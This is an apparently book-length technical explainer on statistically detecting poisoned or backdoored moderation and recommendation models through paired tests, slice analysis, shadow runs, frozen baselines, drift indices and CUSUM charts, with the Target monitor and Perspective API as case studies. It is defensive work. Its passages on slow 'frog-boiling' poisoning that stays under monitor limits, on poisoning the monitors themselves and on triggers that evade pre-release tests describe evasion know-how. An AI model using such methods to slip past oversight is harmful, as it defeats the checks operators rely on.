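If a language model's answers are sampled at random, a single run can mislead. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 by asking each the same 2,000 exam questions ten times. A separate comparison using one answer per question missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed, and a quarter of the changes it found were within the range of noise. Three runs per question would have been enough for fairly reliable scores. If a classifier outputs a probability, engineers can record it along with the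 decision, so they can also see scores moving towards the threshold.

### Why paired comparison is stronger

Suppose the old and new models disagree on 60 of the 5,000 posts. The new model passes 45 posts that the old one flagged and flags 15 that the old one passed. It therefore flags 30 fewer posts overall, which lowers the flag rate by 0.6 percentage points.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 60 posts whose decisions changed. If the update had no overall direction, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the difference between the two counts would typically be around √60, or 7.7. The actual difference is 30:

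$$z=\frac{45-15}{\sqrt{45+15}}=\frac{30}{\sqrt{60}}\approx 3.9$$

Chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about once in 7,400 comparisons.

An engineer who treated the two flag rates as independent samples would reach the opposite conclusion. With both rates near 50%, the standard error of their difference would be:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{5000}+\frac{0.5\times 0.5}{5000}}=0.01$$

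That is 1 percentage point, so a fall of 0.6 points would look like noise if each model had been tested on different posts. Both models saw the same posts, so neither could have had an easier set. The standard error for this paired comparison is √60/5,000, or about 0.15 points.

A paired test, which compares two models' answers to the same questions, has less of an advantage over an unpaired test when the models disagree more often. Kübler and colleagues estimate that ignoring the pairing overstates the uncertainty by about 2.2 times when 10% of answers change. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that a paired test typically needed less than half as many questions as an unpaired one.

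The test assumes that the posts are independent, but near-copies of the same spam message are not. If the 60 posts were 12 groups of five near-identical messages, with nine groups changing one way and three the other, z would be 6/√12, or about 1.7, which could easily be chance. In Kotawala's analysis of the ten highest-ranked models on a harder exam, four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably. After he allowed for similarities between questions on the same subject, the number rose to six.

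A clear result shows that the new model is more lenient on these posts, but it doesn't explain why. Somebody should read all 60 posts, which shouldn't take long. If 40 of the 45 newly passed posts promote the same cryptocurrency, the engineers know where to look in the training data.

The labels show whether each change was for the worse. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) defines a *negative flip* as a case the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. Negative flips can happen without poisoning or tampering. For example, adding a category to a classifier leaves less room between the existing ones, so small shifts can push a case across a boundary.

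Negative flips are difficult to find without labels. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether low confidence in the new model's answers could identify them. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the AUC was 0.82 to 0.85 for questions the old model was known to have answered correctly. Without that information, it was 0.59 to 0.63. Other signals did better on some programming tasks, but none was best on every task.

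### Breaking the changes down by slice

An overall gain can hide a loss in one area. In Cacioli's experiment, Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 points higher than Llama 3 overall, but it got worse on about three physics questions for every two on which it improved. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 overall but did worse in law. These were ordinary updates, so a decline in one area is not by itself a sign of poisoning.

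*RecSys Factory* (2026) describes an advertising recommender that raised revenue by 10% to 31% in four regions of one carrier and made almost no difference in three others. For a second carrier, an analysis predicted that the new model would do worse than the existing rules in nine user groups, so the operator switched those groups back to the rules. An average across both carriers might have hidden the predicted shortfall in those groups.

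A slice can also reveal a change when the overall flag rate hasn't moved. Suppose 30 posts go from flagged to passed and 30 go from passed to flagged, but 12 of the newly passed posts are in Turkish and none of the newly flagged ones are. The overall z is zero, while the z for Turkish is 12/√12, or about 3.5. If changes were equally likely in both directions, a result that extreme would occur at most once in 2,048 tests. A platform with 40 slices would therefore see one by chance in no more than about 2% of its releases.

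Testing 40 independent slices at the usual 5% level would produce about two false alarms per release by chance alone. To account for this, Kübler and colleagues take the slice with the strongest evidence of decline and compare it with simulations of how strong the evidence in the worst slice would be if nothing had changed. They used this test on a compressed Llama model that had lost only 0.11 points overall. The pooled result was consistent with chance (p = 0.21), but the decline in the worst task was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

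### Shadow runs

A reference set contains only what its builders thought to include, so the next step is to test the new model on live traffic. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a system that runs the new model on the same live inputs as the production model and logs both outputs for comparison. In 2025, Uber did this for over 75% of its critical online uses of machine learning.

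*Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) compares shadow runs with isolated tests for AI agents that control robots. The shadow stage caught an average of 17 cases of policy-related drift per experimental run that the isolated tests had missed. This is some evidence that live conditions reveal new problems, although controlling robots is very different from moderating content.

Live posts don't come with labels, but reviewers can compare the two models by labeling only posts on which they disagree. If a platform handles 4 million posts a day and the models disagree on 1.2% of them, they disagree on 48,000 posts a day. Reviewers can label a random 500 that only the old model flagged and a random 500 that only the new model flagged, without being told which model flagged which post. Engineers can also count disagreements by language, topic, link and account, which may reveal a pattern nobody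 thought to test.

A shadow run of a recommender shows which items the new model would have recommended, but not how people would have reacted. Measuring their reactions requires a trial on a small share of users, whose clicks then enter the training logs. It is safer to look for suspicious promotions in the shadow run, before clicks can reinforce them.

Shadow traffic can also be used to test capacity. Meta (2025) reports that Instagram runs more than 1,000 models, with over ten launches a week, and used copied traffic to measure how many requests a new model could handle. Because that test doesn't compare outputs, a model could pass it even if every recommendation had changed.

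An attacker can also get a backdoor through a shadow run by waiting until after the release to post the trigger.

### Limits that block a release

Engineers should set the limits before they see the results, or they may be tempted to explain away an inconvenient result. A moderation platform might block a release if the new model misses any known attack that the old one caught, if the flag rate moves by more than 0.5 points, or if any slice changes by more than chance would explain. An authorised policy change can justify an exception, which a named person should approve and record.

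The checks have to be automatic when updates are frequent. Meta (2024) describes Snapshot Validator, a system that tests each new copy of an advertising model on held-out data to decide whether it can serve users. Meta credits it with cutting the number of corrupted copies by 74% in two years. The system might still miss poisoning if the held-out data came from the same logs as the training data.

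Some common release checks would not detect silent drift. Uber releases models gradually and automatically restores the previous version if error rates, delays or processor use become too high. A model that has started to approve one spammer's posts would look normal on all of these measures. Uber also monitors prediction quality and can block risky releases, which is more relevant to silent drift.

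Counting changes without regard to their direction is also unreliable. Kübler and colleagues considered one rule that rejects a model if its accuracy falls by more than 2 points, and another that rejects it if at least 5% of its answers switch between right and wrong. Both rules would have accepted a compressed 70-billion-parameter model whose accuracy had fallen by 0.3 points, a drop the paired test detected. The second rule would have rejected a smaller model that had 8.7% of its answers switch but showed no sign of lost accuracy.

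### Gradual poisoning and the frozen older model

Limiting the change from one version to the next does not limit the total change. Suppose poisoning lowers a moderation model's flag rate on the reference set by 0.3 points a week. Every update stays within the 0.5-point limit, but after 12 weeks the flag rate has fallen by 3.6 points, for example from 50% to 46.4%.

*AI Integrity* (2026) describes how an attacker could do this to a language model without access to its developer's systems, by repeatedly drawing out undesirable answers and rating them highly. Small declines can also pass without an attack. In *OmniPilot* (2026), a real system that predicts how fast language models will run on different computers accepts a new version only if its error is at most 0.5 percentage points higher than the current version's. In the one update reported, the error rose from 5.89% to 6.19%, which is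 within the limit. Twelve more rises of that size would bring it to nearly 10%.

The paired test may not catch a weekly change this small either. A fall of 0.3 percentage points on 5,000 posts is a net change of 15 posts. If 65 posts changed in total, about as many as in the repeated Llama run, z would be 15/√65, or about 1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96.

A second comparison, with a frozen older model, solves this problem. After 12 weeks, the net change from that model is 180 posts. Even if 300 posts had changed in total, z would be 180/√300, or about 10. If the platform also limited the total change to 1.5 points, it would block the sixth update.

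The frozen model has to remain usable, along with its tokenizer and supporting code. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (2025) describes a release system for attack detectors in which versions cannot be changed and several can run side by side. The choice of version also matters. *RecSys Factory* reports a bug that had silently corrupted a recommender's training data for an unknown period. A model from that period would have been a poor baseline because it could have the same fault as the new model.

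Over a year, a platform may also make legitimate changes, such as relaxing a rule, adding a language and correcting thousands of labels, so a large difference from the frozen model is normal. Labels for both the old and new policies can help separate these effects. If a relaxed rule accounts for 2.5 points of a 3.6-point fall, engineers need to explain only the remaining 1.1. For a recommender, the comparison has to leave out products that didn't exist when the older model was trained.

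The older model will eventually be too out of date for a useful comparison. The platform can then replace it with a newer one, but only after people have reviewed the total change since the last frozen version. Replacing it automatically every month would let the effects of a slow attack become part of the new baseline. Keeping two frozen models, perhaps three months and a year old, makes this less likely.

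### What a clean result proves

Suppose the new model makes no mistakes on $n$ independent cases. If its true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If a model has no failures in n tests, its failure rate on similar cases is probably below 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With no failures on 500 known attacks, the failure rate on similar attacks is probably below 0.6%. With no failures on 200 posts in one language, the limit is 1.5%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000 posts with no failures.

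"Similar" means the cases are like a random sample of the traffic in question. Fifty copies of one scam provide little more evidence than one copy. The bound also fails if engineers keep adjusting the model until it passes, because the cases are then no longer an independent test.

The bound does not cover a trigger that is absent from the set. If the trigger is a phrase that occurs in one post in 100,000, a random sample of 5,000 posts has only about a 5% chance of including it. Even if the sample included the phrase, it would add only one changed decision to the dozens that noise can cause.

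Comparing the models' internal calculations may provide evidence of an attack when comparing their decisions doesn't. Pasini, Kim and Tonella (2026), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis*, summarise the values inside a network's layers as histograms while it processes ordinary test inputs. They repeatedly train and update clean models to learn how much these histograms normally change, then flag updates that change them by an amount outside that range. Their method needs no examples of the trigger and was 95% accurate after one update in tests on four datasets with eight kinds of attack.

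Accuracy fell to 89% after several harmless updates, so accumulated change is a problem for this method too. If the method flagged 5% of clean updates, a platform with ten launches a week would have 26 false alarms a year to investigate. The method also doesn't identify a trigger that would help investigators tell these from real attacks.

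## Monitoring recommendations and moderation decisions over time

A backdoor can go undetected in every test before a release and take effect only later, so a platform also has to track the model's decisions on live traffic and compare them with earlier ones. This is difficult because an attack may change only a few decisions, while holidays, sales and news events change many.

### What to record

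| Measure | What a change could indicate | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure share by item, seller and topic | Promotion or burial of a product | Promotion in one rare context |
| Items that often appear after a particular item | A triggered promotion | Triggers too rare to count |
| Flag rate by slice | A more lenient or stricter model | Equal numbers of errors in both directions |
| Score distribution by slice | Scores moving towards the threshold | A few posts that contain a trigger |
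| Successful appeals | Wrongful removals | Violating posts that the model passed |
| Human review of a random sample | Errors in either direction | Rare errors |

Counting recommendations by seller can help reveal a promotion that an attacker has spread across many products. Suppose each of a seller's 200 products normally appears in 100 recommendation lists a day. If every product rises to 120 lists, none stands out, because a count of 100 often varies by 10 or 20 by chance. But the seller's total rises from 20,000 appearances to 24,000, and chance would typically move that total by only about 140.

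Scores can give an earlier warning than decisions. If a model removes posts that score 0.80 or more, and its scores for one kind of scam fall from 0.95 to 0.85, the removal rate stays the same. Another drop of the same size would let the scam through.

Engineers should count successful appeals by the date of the original decision. People may take days or weeks to appeal, so counting by appeal date mixes decisions from several versions of the model. Appeals also reveal only wrongful removals, because a spammer whose post stayed up has no reason to appeal.

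*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which discusses fraud detection, points out that when corrections arrive late, poisoned data can enter retraining before anyone detects it. The corrupted labels are then the ones engineers would normally use to check the model.

Human review of a random sample can find violations that the model passed and nobody reported. Netflix does something similar for the language models that check its short explanations of recommendations before members see them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a weekly human review of about 300 explanations, including some that the checking model passed at once, some it passed after a revision and some it rejected. At least three people rate each explanation, and an alert goes out if the model's agreement with the majority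 falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater's. This limit is looser for harder samples because the raters disagree more.

The checking model stayed within that limit throughout a five-week trial, but the reviewers still found problems that the agreement figures did not show. For example, some texts compared two stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts.

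A sample of 300 posts is too small to measure rare errors. If 0.5% of the posts that a moderation model passes break the rules, the sample will contain an average of one or two violations. If the true rate doubles, the average will rise to three, but chance could easily produce that difference. Reviewers can find more errors by sampling extra posts that scored just below the threshold, then weighting the results to match real traffic. Part of the sample should still be random, because a backdoor can give a violating post a score near zero, well below the range of the extra posts.

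### How averages hide a targeted promotion

In the AlignPoison test on industrial products, Zhang and colleagues raised the target's hit rate after the trigger item by 36.7 percentage points. If 0.5% of sessions end with the trigger item and the target's exposure stays the same in all other sessions, its overall exposure share rises by only about 0.18 percentage points.

An increase of about 0.18 percentage points takes an item that normally appears in 0.01% of lists to about 0.19%, nineteen times its usual level. For an item that normally appears in 2% of lists, the same increase is a relative rise of 9%, which a small discount could also cause. Attackers have most reason to promote obscure items, so counts for individual items are worth keeping.

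An average over the whole catalogue would not change at all. If every list has ten places and the catalogue has a million items, the average item appears in 0.001% of lists whichever items the model picks. An average over a product category would change only slightly. A category that appears in 5% of lists might rise to 5.18%, assuming the target goes into lists that had nothing else from its category.

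The change is clearest among sessions that end with the trigger, where the target goes from appearing in almost no lists to appearing in more than a third of them. The platform doesn't know which item is the trigger, so it has to keep these counts for many items.

Moderation averages have the same weakness. Suppose posts containing a trigger phrase make up 0.05% of traffic, and the model used to flag all of them. If a backdoor makes it pass them all, a flag rate of 2.00% falls to 1.95%, or five fewer flags per 10,000 posts.

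### Watching a million items

Monitoring counts for individual items produces many false alarms. If a platform monitors a million items, and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per check, every check will produce about 1,000 false alarms. Checking every four hours would produce about 6,000 a day, too many to investigate by hand.

*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) distinguishes three quantities that an operator might want to limit: the chance of any false alarm, the expected number of false alarms, and the expected share of alarms that are false. The simplest way to limit the first is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable chance by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm in one check at 5%, the chance of a false alarm for each of the million items must be at most 0.05/1,000,000, or one in 20 million.

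The stricter limit makes it only slightly harder to detect the promotion of an obscure item. If an item normally appears in 100 lists a day and varies only by chance, the alarm level rises from about 130 lists to about 160. The promoted item in the example would appear in about 1,900. Real demand varies more than pure chance, so a platform should set these levels from its own history.

Limiting the share of false alarms suits a team that can investigate some of them. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* does this using p-values. An item's p-value is the probability of seeing a count at least as unusual as the observed one if nothing had changed. The procedure ranks the items from the smallest p-value upwards and finds the largest $k$ for which:

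$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{kq}{m}$$

Here $p_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th smallest p-value, $m$ is the number of items and $q$ is the acceptable share of false alarms. The platform investigates the $k$ items with the smallest p-values. With a million items and $q$ at 10%, it could investigate 50 items if the 50th smallest p-value were at most 0.000005. About five of the 50 would be false alarms on average. On a busy sale day, many items really change, so $k$ grows and the p-value limit rises for every item.

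None of these corrections removes alarms caused by real changes in demand. A toy that becomes fashionable appears in more lists, so the alarm is statistically correct even though nobody has attacked the system. Engineers can reduce these alarms by also requiring a minimum increase, such as a fivefold rise and at least 1,000 extra lists.

A persistence rule, which requires an alarm at several checks in a row, reduces false alarms from short-lived noise. Requiring two in a row would cut the 1,000 false alarms to one if false alarms at successive checks were independent, but they are not, because popular items tend to stay popular. If a fifth of the items that raise an alarm do so again at the next check, 200 remain. The rule delays a real alarm by four hours but seldom loses one, because a poisoned model normally keeps promoting its target until at least the next update.

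Pairs of items are harder to monitor than single items, since a million items form about 500 billion pairs. However, each list holds only ten items, so at most 100 products can each appear in 10% or more of the lists that follow any one trigger item. A platform that tracks its 1,000 best-sellers as triggers therefore has at most 100,000 such pairs to store. It can then investigate pairs that were absent the week before, which would include AlignPoison's target.

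### Comparing two distributions

A flag rate is a single number, but a moderation model's scores form a whole distribution. The *population stability index*, or PSI, compares two distributions after sorting the scores into groups, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2:

$$\text{PSI}=\sum_i (p_i-q_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

Here $q_i$ is the share of scores in group $i$ during a reference period, and $p_i$ is the share now. The index is zero if the shares are identical. As a rule of thumb, *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data quality in medical AI, treats a PSI below 0.1 as a very slight change and one above 0.2 as significant. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), which concerns credit scoring, gives 0.25 as the usual upper limit.

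These limits are a poor fit for moderation because flagged posts, the group that matters, are a small share of the total. With two groups, flagged and not flagged, a fall in the flag rate from 2.0% to 1.9% gives a PSI of 0.00005, and a fall from 2.0% to 0.1% gives only 0.057. By the rule of thumb, the second fall would be a very slight change, although the model would be flagging only one post for every twenty it used to flag.

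The credit-scoring review also reports that the limit should depend on the number of groups and the size of the samples. When nothing has changed, the average PSI is roughly $(B-1)(1/n+1/m)$ for $B$ groups and samples of $n$ and $m$ posts. With ten groups and two samples of 100 posts, this average is 0.18, so a limit of 0.1 would raise frequent false alarms. Increasing both samples to 10,000 posts lowers the average to 0.0018, so the same limit would miss large changes.

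The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* avoids the choice of groups. For every possible score $x$, it compares the share of posts that score $x$ or less in each period, then takes the largest gap:

$$D=\max_x |F_1(x)-F_2(x)|$$

JMP's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov Test* compares particle counts from two furnaces. Their cumulative shares differ most where they are 0.9 and 0.2, so $D$ is 0.7. With 10,000 posts in each period, a $D$ above about 0.019 is significant at the 5% level.

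This test detects broad shifts in scores well. If the share of posts scoring below 0.5 rises from 90% to 93%, $D$ is at least 0.03, even if the flag rate hasn't changed. But a fall in the flag rate from 2.0% to 1.9% shifts the curve by only 0.001 at the removal threshold, which is far too little to exceed the limit. With 4 million posts in each period, the limit drops to about 0.001, but then harmless daily changes will exceed it too.

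*Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) points out that running the test on each feature separately ignores changes in how features relate to one another. For example, scores for Turkish posts might fall while scores for German posts rise by the same amount. The overall distribution of scores and the mix of languages could stay the same, so the platform has to run the test within each language to detect the change.

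### Adding up small changes with CUSUM

A change too small to stand out on any one day can still be clear over several weeks. Statisticians first studied change detection for factory quality control in the 1920s and 1930s (Halme and Koivunen, 2026, *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*). Walter Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a measurement falls outside fixed limits. E. S. Page later proposed adding up deviations over time, which became the *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) chart.

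Suppose a moderation model normally flags 2.0% of the 10,000 posts a day in one language. Chance alone gives the daily flag rate a standard deviation of:

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.02\times0.98}{10{,}000}}=0.0014$$

That is 0.14 percentage points, or 14 posts. Poisoned labels then lower the true rate to 1.9%, which means ten fewer flags a day.

A Shewhart chart with a limit three standard deviations below normal raises an alarm when the rate falls below 2.0 − 3×0.14 = 1.58%. After the change, the rate falls that low on about 1.1% of days, so the alarm takes about 90 days on average. Without the change, a false alarm would occur about once in 740 days.

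A CUSUM for a fall keeps a running total $S$:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\; S_{t-1}+(\mu_0-x_t)-k\right)$$

Here $\mu_0$ is the normal rate, $x_t$ is today's rate and $k$ is an allowance for ordinary variation. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a limit $h$. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best allowance is half the change the operator wants to detect, so here $k$ is 0.05 points.

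If the rate is 1.85% on the first day, the total becomes 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10. A rate of 2.05% on the second day returns the total to zero, because 0.10 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. A rate of 1.80% on the third day raises it to 0.15. While the true rate is 2.0%, each day subtracts 0.05 on average, and the total stays near zero. Once the true rate falls to 1.9%, each day adds 0.05 on average.

The limit $h$ determines how often false alarms occur. Bourazas gives an approximation by the statistician David Siegmund for the average number of days until an alarm, with $k$ and $h$ measured in standard deviations:

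$$\text{days}\approx\frac{e^{2k(h+1.166)}-2k(h+1.166)-1}{2k^2}$$

With $k$ at 0.357 and $h$ at 6.24 standard deviations (0.87 points), the CUSUM gives a false alarm about once every 750 days. To find the detection delay after the change, the engineer subtracts the size of the change from $k$, which gives −0.357, and uses the same formula to get about 17 days. The CUSUM detects the change more than five times as fast as the Shewhart chart, with almost the same false-alarm rate.

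The Shewhart chart is still useful for detecting large changes. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, compares the average number of measurements different charts take before an alarm. The charts it compares look for changes in either direction, and the CUSUM has an allowance of half a standard deviation.

| Size of the lasting change, in standard deviations | Shewhart chart | CUSUM |
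|---|---|---|
| None (false alarm) | 370 | 465 |
| 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.0 |

Operators often run both charts for this reason. Some instead add rules to the Shewhart chart, such as an alarm after seven days in a row on the same side of normal. According to the textbook chapter, such rules detect small changes sooner but make false alarms much more frequent.

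The problem of multiple tests returns when a platform runs many CUSUMs. If 40 slices each have one false alarm in 750 days, the platform gets one about every 19 days. To get back to one in 750 days overall, the platform needs to set each slice's limit to allow one in 30,000 days. For slices like the one in the example, this increases the average delay from 17 days to about 31. Halme and Koivunen explain that the increase is modest because the delay grows roughly with the logarithm of the time between false alarms.

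These calculations assume that each day's noise is independent, which is rarely true. A big football match can raise the number of abusive posts for several days. Bourazas shows that a CUSUM designed to raise one false alarm in 200 measurements can raise one in 38 if consecutive measurements have a correlation of 0.5. The usual remedy is to predict each day's rate from the season, the day of the week and recent days, then run the CUSUM on the prediction errors.

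That remedy depends on a good prediction. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) ran CUSUM on the errors of models that predict what will happen next in an AI agent's environment. The false-positive rate was above 95% because the size of the errors naturally varied over time. A moderation platform should therefore test its CUSUM charts on several months of past data before relying on them.

### Target's relevance monitor

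Published accounts of live monitoring are rare, but Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *MOSS*, describe a system that the US retailer Target has run for more than six months. Every four hours, it samples products and the items that Target's recommenders show beside them. OpenAI's language model o3 reads the product titles and scores each pair's relevance from 1 to 10. A score of 3 or less raises an alert, and the model then classifies the fault in response to a second prompt, for example as a wrong category or a data problem.

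The monitor has led engineers to two confirmed defects. One was a statistical error in a collaborative-filtering step, which harmed recommendations for less popular items in a few categories. Nesen and colleagues note that clicks and sales averaged over the whole shop could easily have hidden it. The other was in how the system filled empty places in a list. It showed an adult horror novel beside a children's board book. In a test on 99 products, a newer set of algorithms reduced the share of pairs with an alert from 41.6% to 9.8%.

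Both defects were accidents, but poisoned data could produce similar symptoms. They also show that a monitor can be useful even if its individual judgments are unreliable. On 419 human-labelled pairs, nearly half of the deployed version's alerts were wrong (precision 0.529), and it missed about 42% of the bad pairs (recall 0.584). If a defect produces ten bad pairs and the misses are independent, the chance of missing all ten is less than one in 5,000. Similar pairs probably get similar scores, so the real chance is higher.

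An earlier prompt did better, with a precision of 0.574 and a recall of 0.753 on nearly the same pairs. Target chose the newer prompt because it raised fewer alerts, worked better on the most common type of recommendation and gave answers that software could read more reliably. Even so, one production run raised alerts on 28.4% of 1,773 pairs, or about 500.

Target's system also checks for drift in its own results. The check for abrupt change compares each run with the previous seven days. It issues a warning if the average score falls by 1.5 points or the alert rate rises by 15 percentage points, and a critical alert at 2.5 points or 25 percentage points. A sudden rise of 2 points in the score also triggers an alert, because a data fault is more likely than a real improvement. The check for gradual change compares the last seven days with the last 30, and warns at 1 point or 10 percentage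 points. Target's staff chose these limits by judgment and have not yet measured how long the checks take to detect drift or how often they raise false alarms.

The checks also guard against a change in o3, which Target uses through an online service and doesn't control. Log-probability tests, covered in the next section, detect such a change more directly.

A relevance monitor can miss deliberate promotion. In the example from Zhang and colleagues, the poisoned recommender put a hose clamp first for someone buying workshop tools. A language model asked whether the clamp was relevant would probably give it a good score. The fault is that the clamp appears far too often after one particular item, and only exposure counts would reveal that.

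Even an irrelevant target would barely affect the average score. Suppose it scores 5 points less than the item it displaces and takes one of the ten places in 36.7% of the lists for 0.5% of sessions. The average over all sessions would fall by less than 0.001 points, while a warning requires a fall of 1.5 points. The monitor could still raise an alert on the pair if it happened to sample the trigger item.

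### Slow attacks and corrupted baselines

An attacker who knows about a monitor can try to stay below its limits. *A Survey on Secure and Private Federated Learning Using Blockchain* (2023) describes the *frog-boiling attack*, in which an attacker disrupts a network without ever crossing the threshold for rejection. The name comes from the story that a frog will stay in water that heats up slowly.

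Monitors with moving baselines are especially vulnerable to gradual change. Suppose the alert rate rises by 0.8 percentage points a day in a design like Target's. The middle of the seven-day window is 11.5 days later than the middle of the 30-day window, so the difference between the two averages settles at about 9 points, just under the limit of 10. The alert rate could climb from 28% to 52% in a month without a warning, unless the average score fell fast enough to trigger its own check.

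A fixed baseline allows a CUSUM to detect slow drift. If a moderation model's flag rate fell from 2.0% by 0.001 percentage points a day, the CUSUM in the example would typically raise an alarm within about three months, when the true rate was still around 1.91%. If engineers instead used the average of the last 30 days as the baseline, the gap would stay at about 0.015 points, well within the allowance of 0.05, and the CUSUM total would keep falling back towards zero.

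Replacing an outdated baseline needs the same care as replacing a frozen model. Engineers should check that the reference period was clean. If the poisoning began before that period, the monitor treats the poisoned behaviour as normal and may raise an alarm when somebody fixes it.

Some monitors learn what is normal from recent data, so an attacker can poison the monitor as well as the model. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) distinguishes poisoning meant to make the monitor miss a later attack from poisoning meant to flood operators with false alarms, after which they may raise the alert thresholds or stop reading the alerts. However, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) found in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* that adding more poisoned samples sometimes made it harder to fool a malware classifier and its drift detector at the same time.

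The periods a monitor compares also determine which changes it can detect. Hinder and colleagues proved that comparing each week with the week before cannot reveal an established weekly pattern, such as a promotion that appears every Saturday. Comparing each week with a fixed period also misses a weekly pattern if the pattern's average matches that period, as might happen when a model is too lenient on Mondays and too strict on Tuesdays. In simulations, comparing recent data with all earlier data detected a repeating change that comparing adjacent periods did not.

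Hinder and colleagues also used this property to avoid false alarms. When they looked for leaks in a water network, a monitor with one-day windows detected weekends, while one with one-week windows mainly detected the leak. A platform can combine several window lengths so that a change goes undetected only if it escapes all of them.

### Telling an attack from ordinary change

Drift alarms alone are weak evidence of an attack. *Online AutoML* (2026) poisoned the training data of classifiers for networks of connected devices and ran a common drift detector on the results. The number of alarms varied greatly with the classifier, the type of attack and the amount of poison.

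*Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (2018) lists three features that distinguish an attacker's changes from ordinary drift. The attacker's changes affect only malicious examples, depend on the model in use, and are designed to make that model fail. On a moderation platform, a new slang word will usually appear in both harmless and abusive posts. If the wording changes only in posts selling one kind of counterfeit, a day after a new model starts catching them, an attacker is a more likely explanation than ordinary drift.

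People can change their posts to get past a moderation filter, but when someone poisons the model, the posts may not change at all. Comparing the current model with a frozen older one is then more useful than looking for changes in the posts. If the current model starts flagging fewer posts and the older one does not, engineers can start looking for the cause in the model.

Operators of a recommender can also check which sellers benefit from a change in exposure. A heatwave raises the exposure of electric fans from dozens of sellers, along with searches and sales. Fake accounts are more likely to raise the exposure of one seller's fan, perhaps from the hour a new recommendation model goes live. An honest advertising campaign can also favour a single seller, so this evidence justifies an investigation but not a penalty.

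Attackers can also hide behind genuine events. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) warns that attackers may inject poisoned data during real drift, and that even a small amount can significantly slow a model's adaptation. Election nights and big sales are therefore bad times to switch off alarms, even though most will be false. The platform can instead compare each item or slice with similar ones during the event, so that an item whose exposure has risen fiftyfold still stands out when the exposure of similar items has only doubled.

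## Detecting changes in a model that another company runs

Some platforms buy moderation or ranking from another company. They send each post or user history to the provider's API (application programming interface), and the provider's servers return a score, a decision or a ranked list. The buyer cannot search the model's weights, compare its files or audit its training data. It also cannot keep a copy of the old model, so after an update its only evidence of how that model behaved is the outputs it saved.

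The buyer can still monitor its own flag rates, but those rates also change when the posts change. To find out whether the model has changed, the buyer has to send the provider the same inputs again and compare the outputs.

### Perspective API

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that scores comments for toxicity from 0 to 1. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. Jigsaw retrained it to correct weaknesses and biases. Nobody has suggested that it was attacked, so its changes give an idea of how much ordinary maintenance can alter a model that another company runs.

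In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentence openings for testing whether language models produce abuse. Its builders had scored the openings with Perspective before September 2020. When the researchers sent them to the service again in February 2023, the number scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676. This is a 46% drop, although the paper gives 49% and Hartmann and colleagues repeat that figure. About 10,000 openings changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed from non-toxic to toxic.

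Many of the new scores look like corrections. The score for the start of a sentence about arthropods fell from 0.84 in the old version to 0.11 in the new one. Scores for some openings with swear words inside longer words rose from low to high.

The effect on a website could still have been large. The number of full sentences in the collection scoring 0.75 or more fell from about 25,000 to 5,228, so a site that hid everything in that range would have hidden about a fifth as many. Scores for ordinary comments probably changed less. The builders had used the old scores to pick equal numbers of sentences from four score ranges, so the highest range, including the old model's mistakes in it, was heavily overrepresented compared with normal traffic.

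The updates also changed research results. HELM, a benchmark that compares language models, had been running for less than six months and had used Perspective to score text from 37 models at different times. After rescoring, 13 models had a different share of toxic outputs and 24 changed rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd, although its text had not changed.

Jigsaw announced some updates to a mailing list but said it could not announce them all. Hartmann and colleagues also criticise the lack of changelogs and of any way to pin a version. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives Perspective's last day as 31 December 2026 and rules out direct help with migration. A platform that still uses Perspective has until then to run it and its replacement on the same posts. After that, only saved scores will be available for comparison. Hartmann and colleagues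 have published scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, which can be compared with the scores of later services.

### Version names and fixed posts

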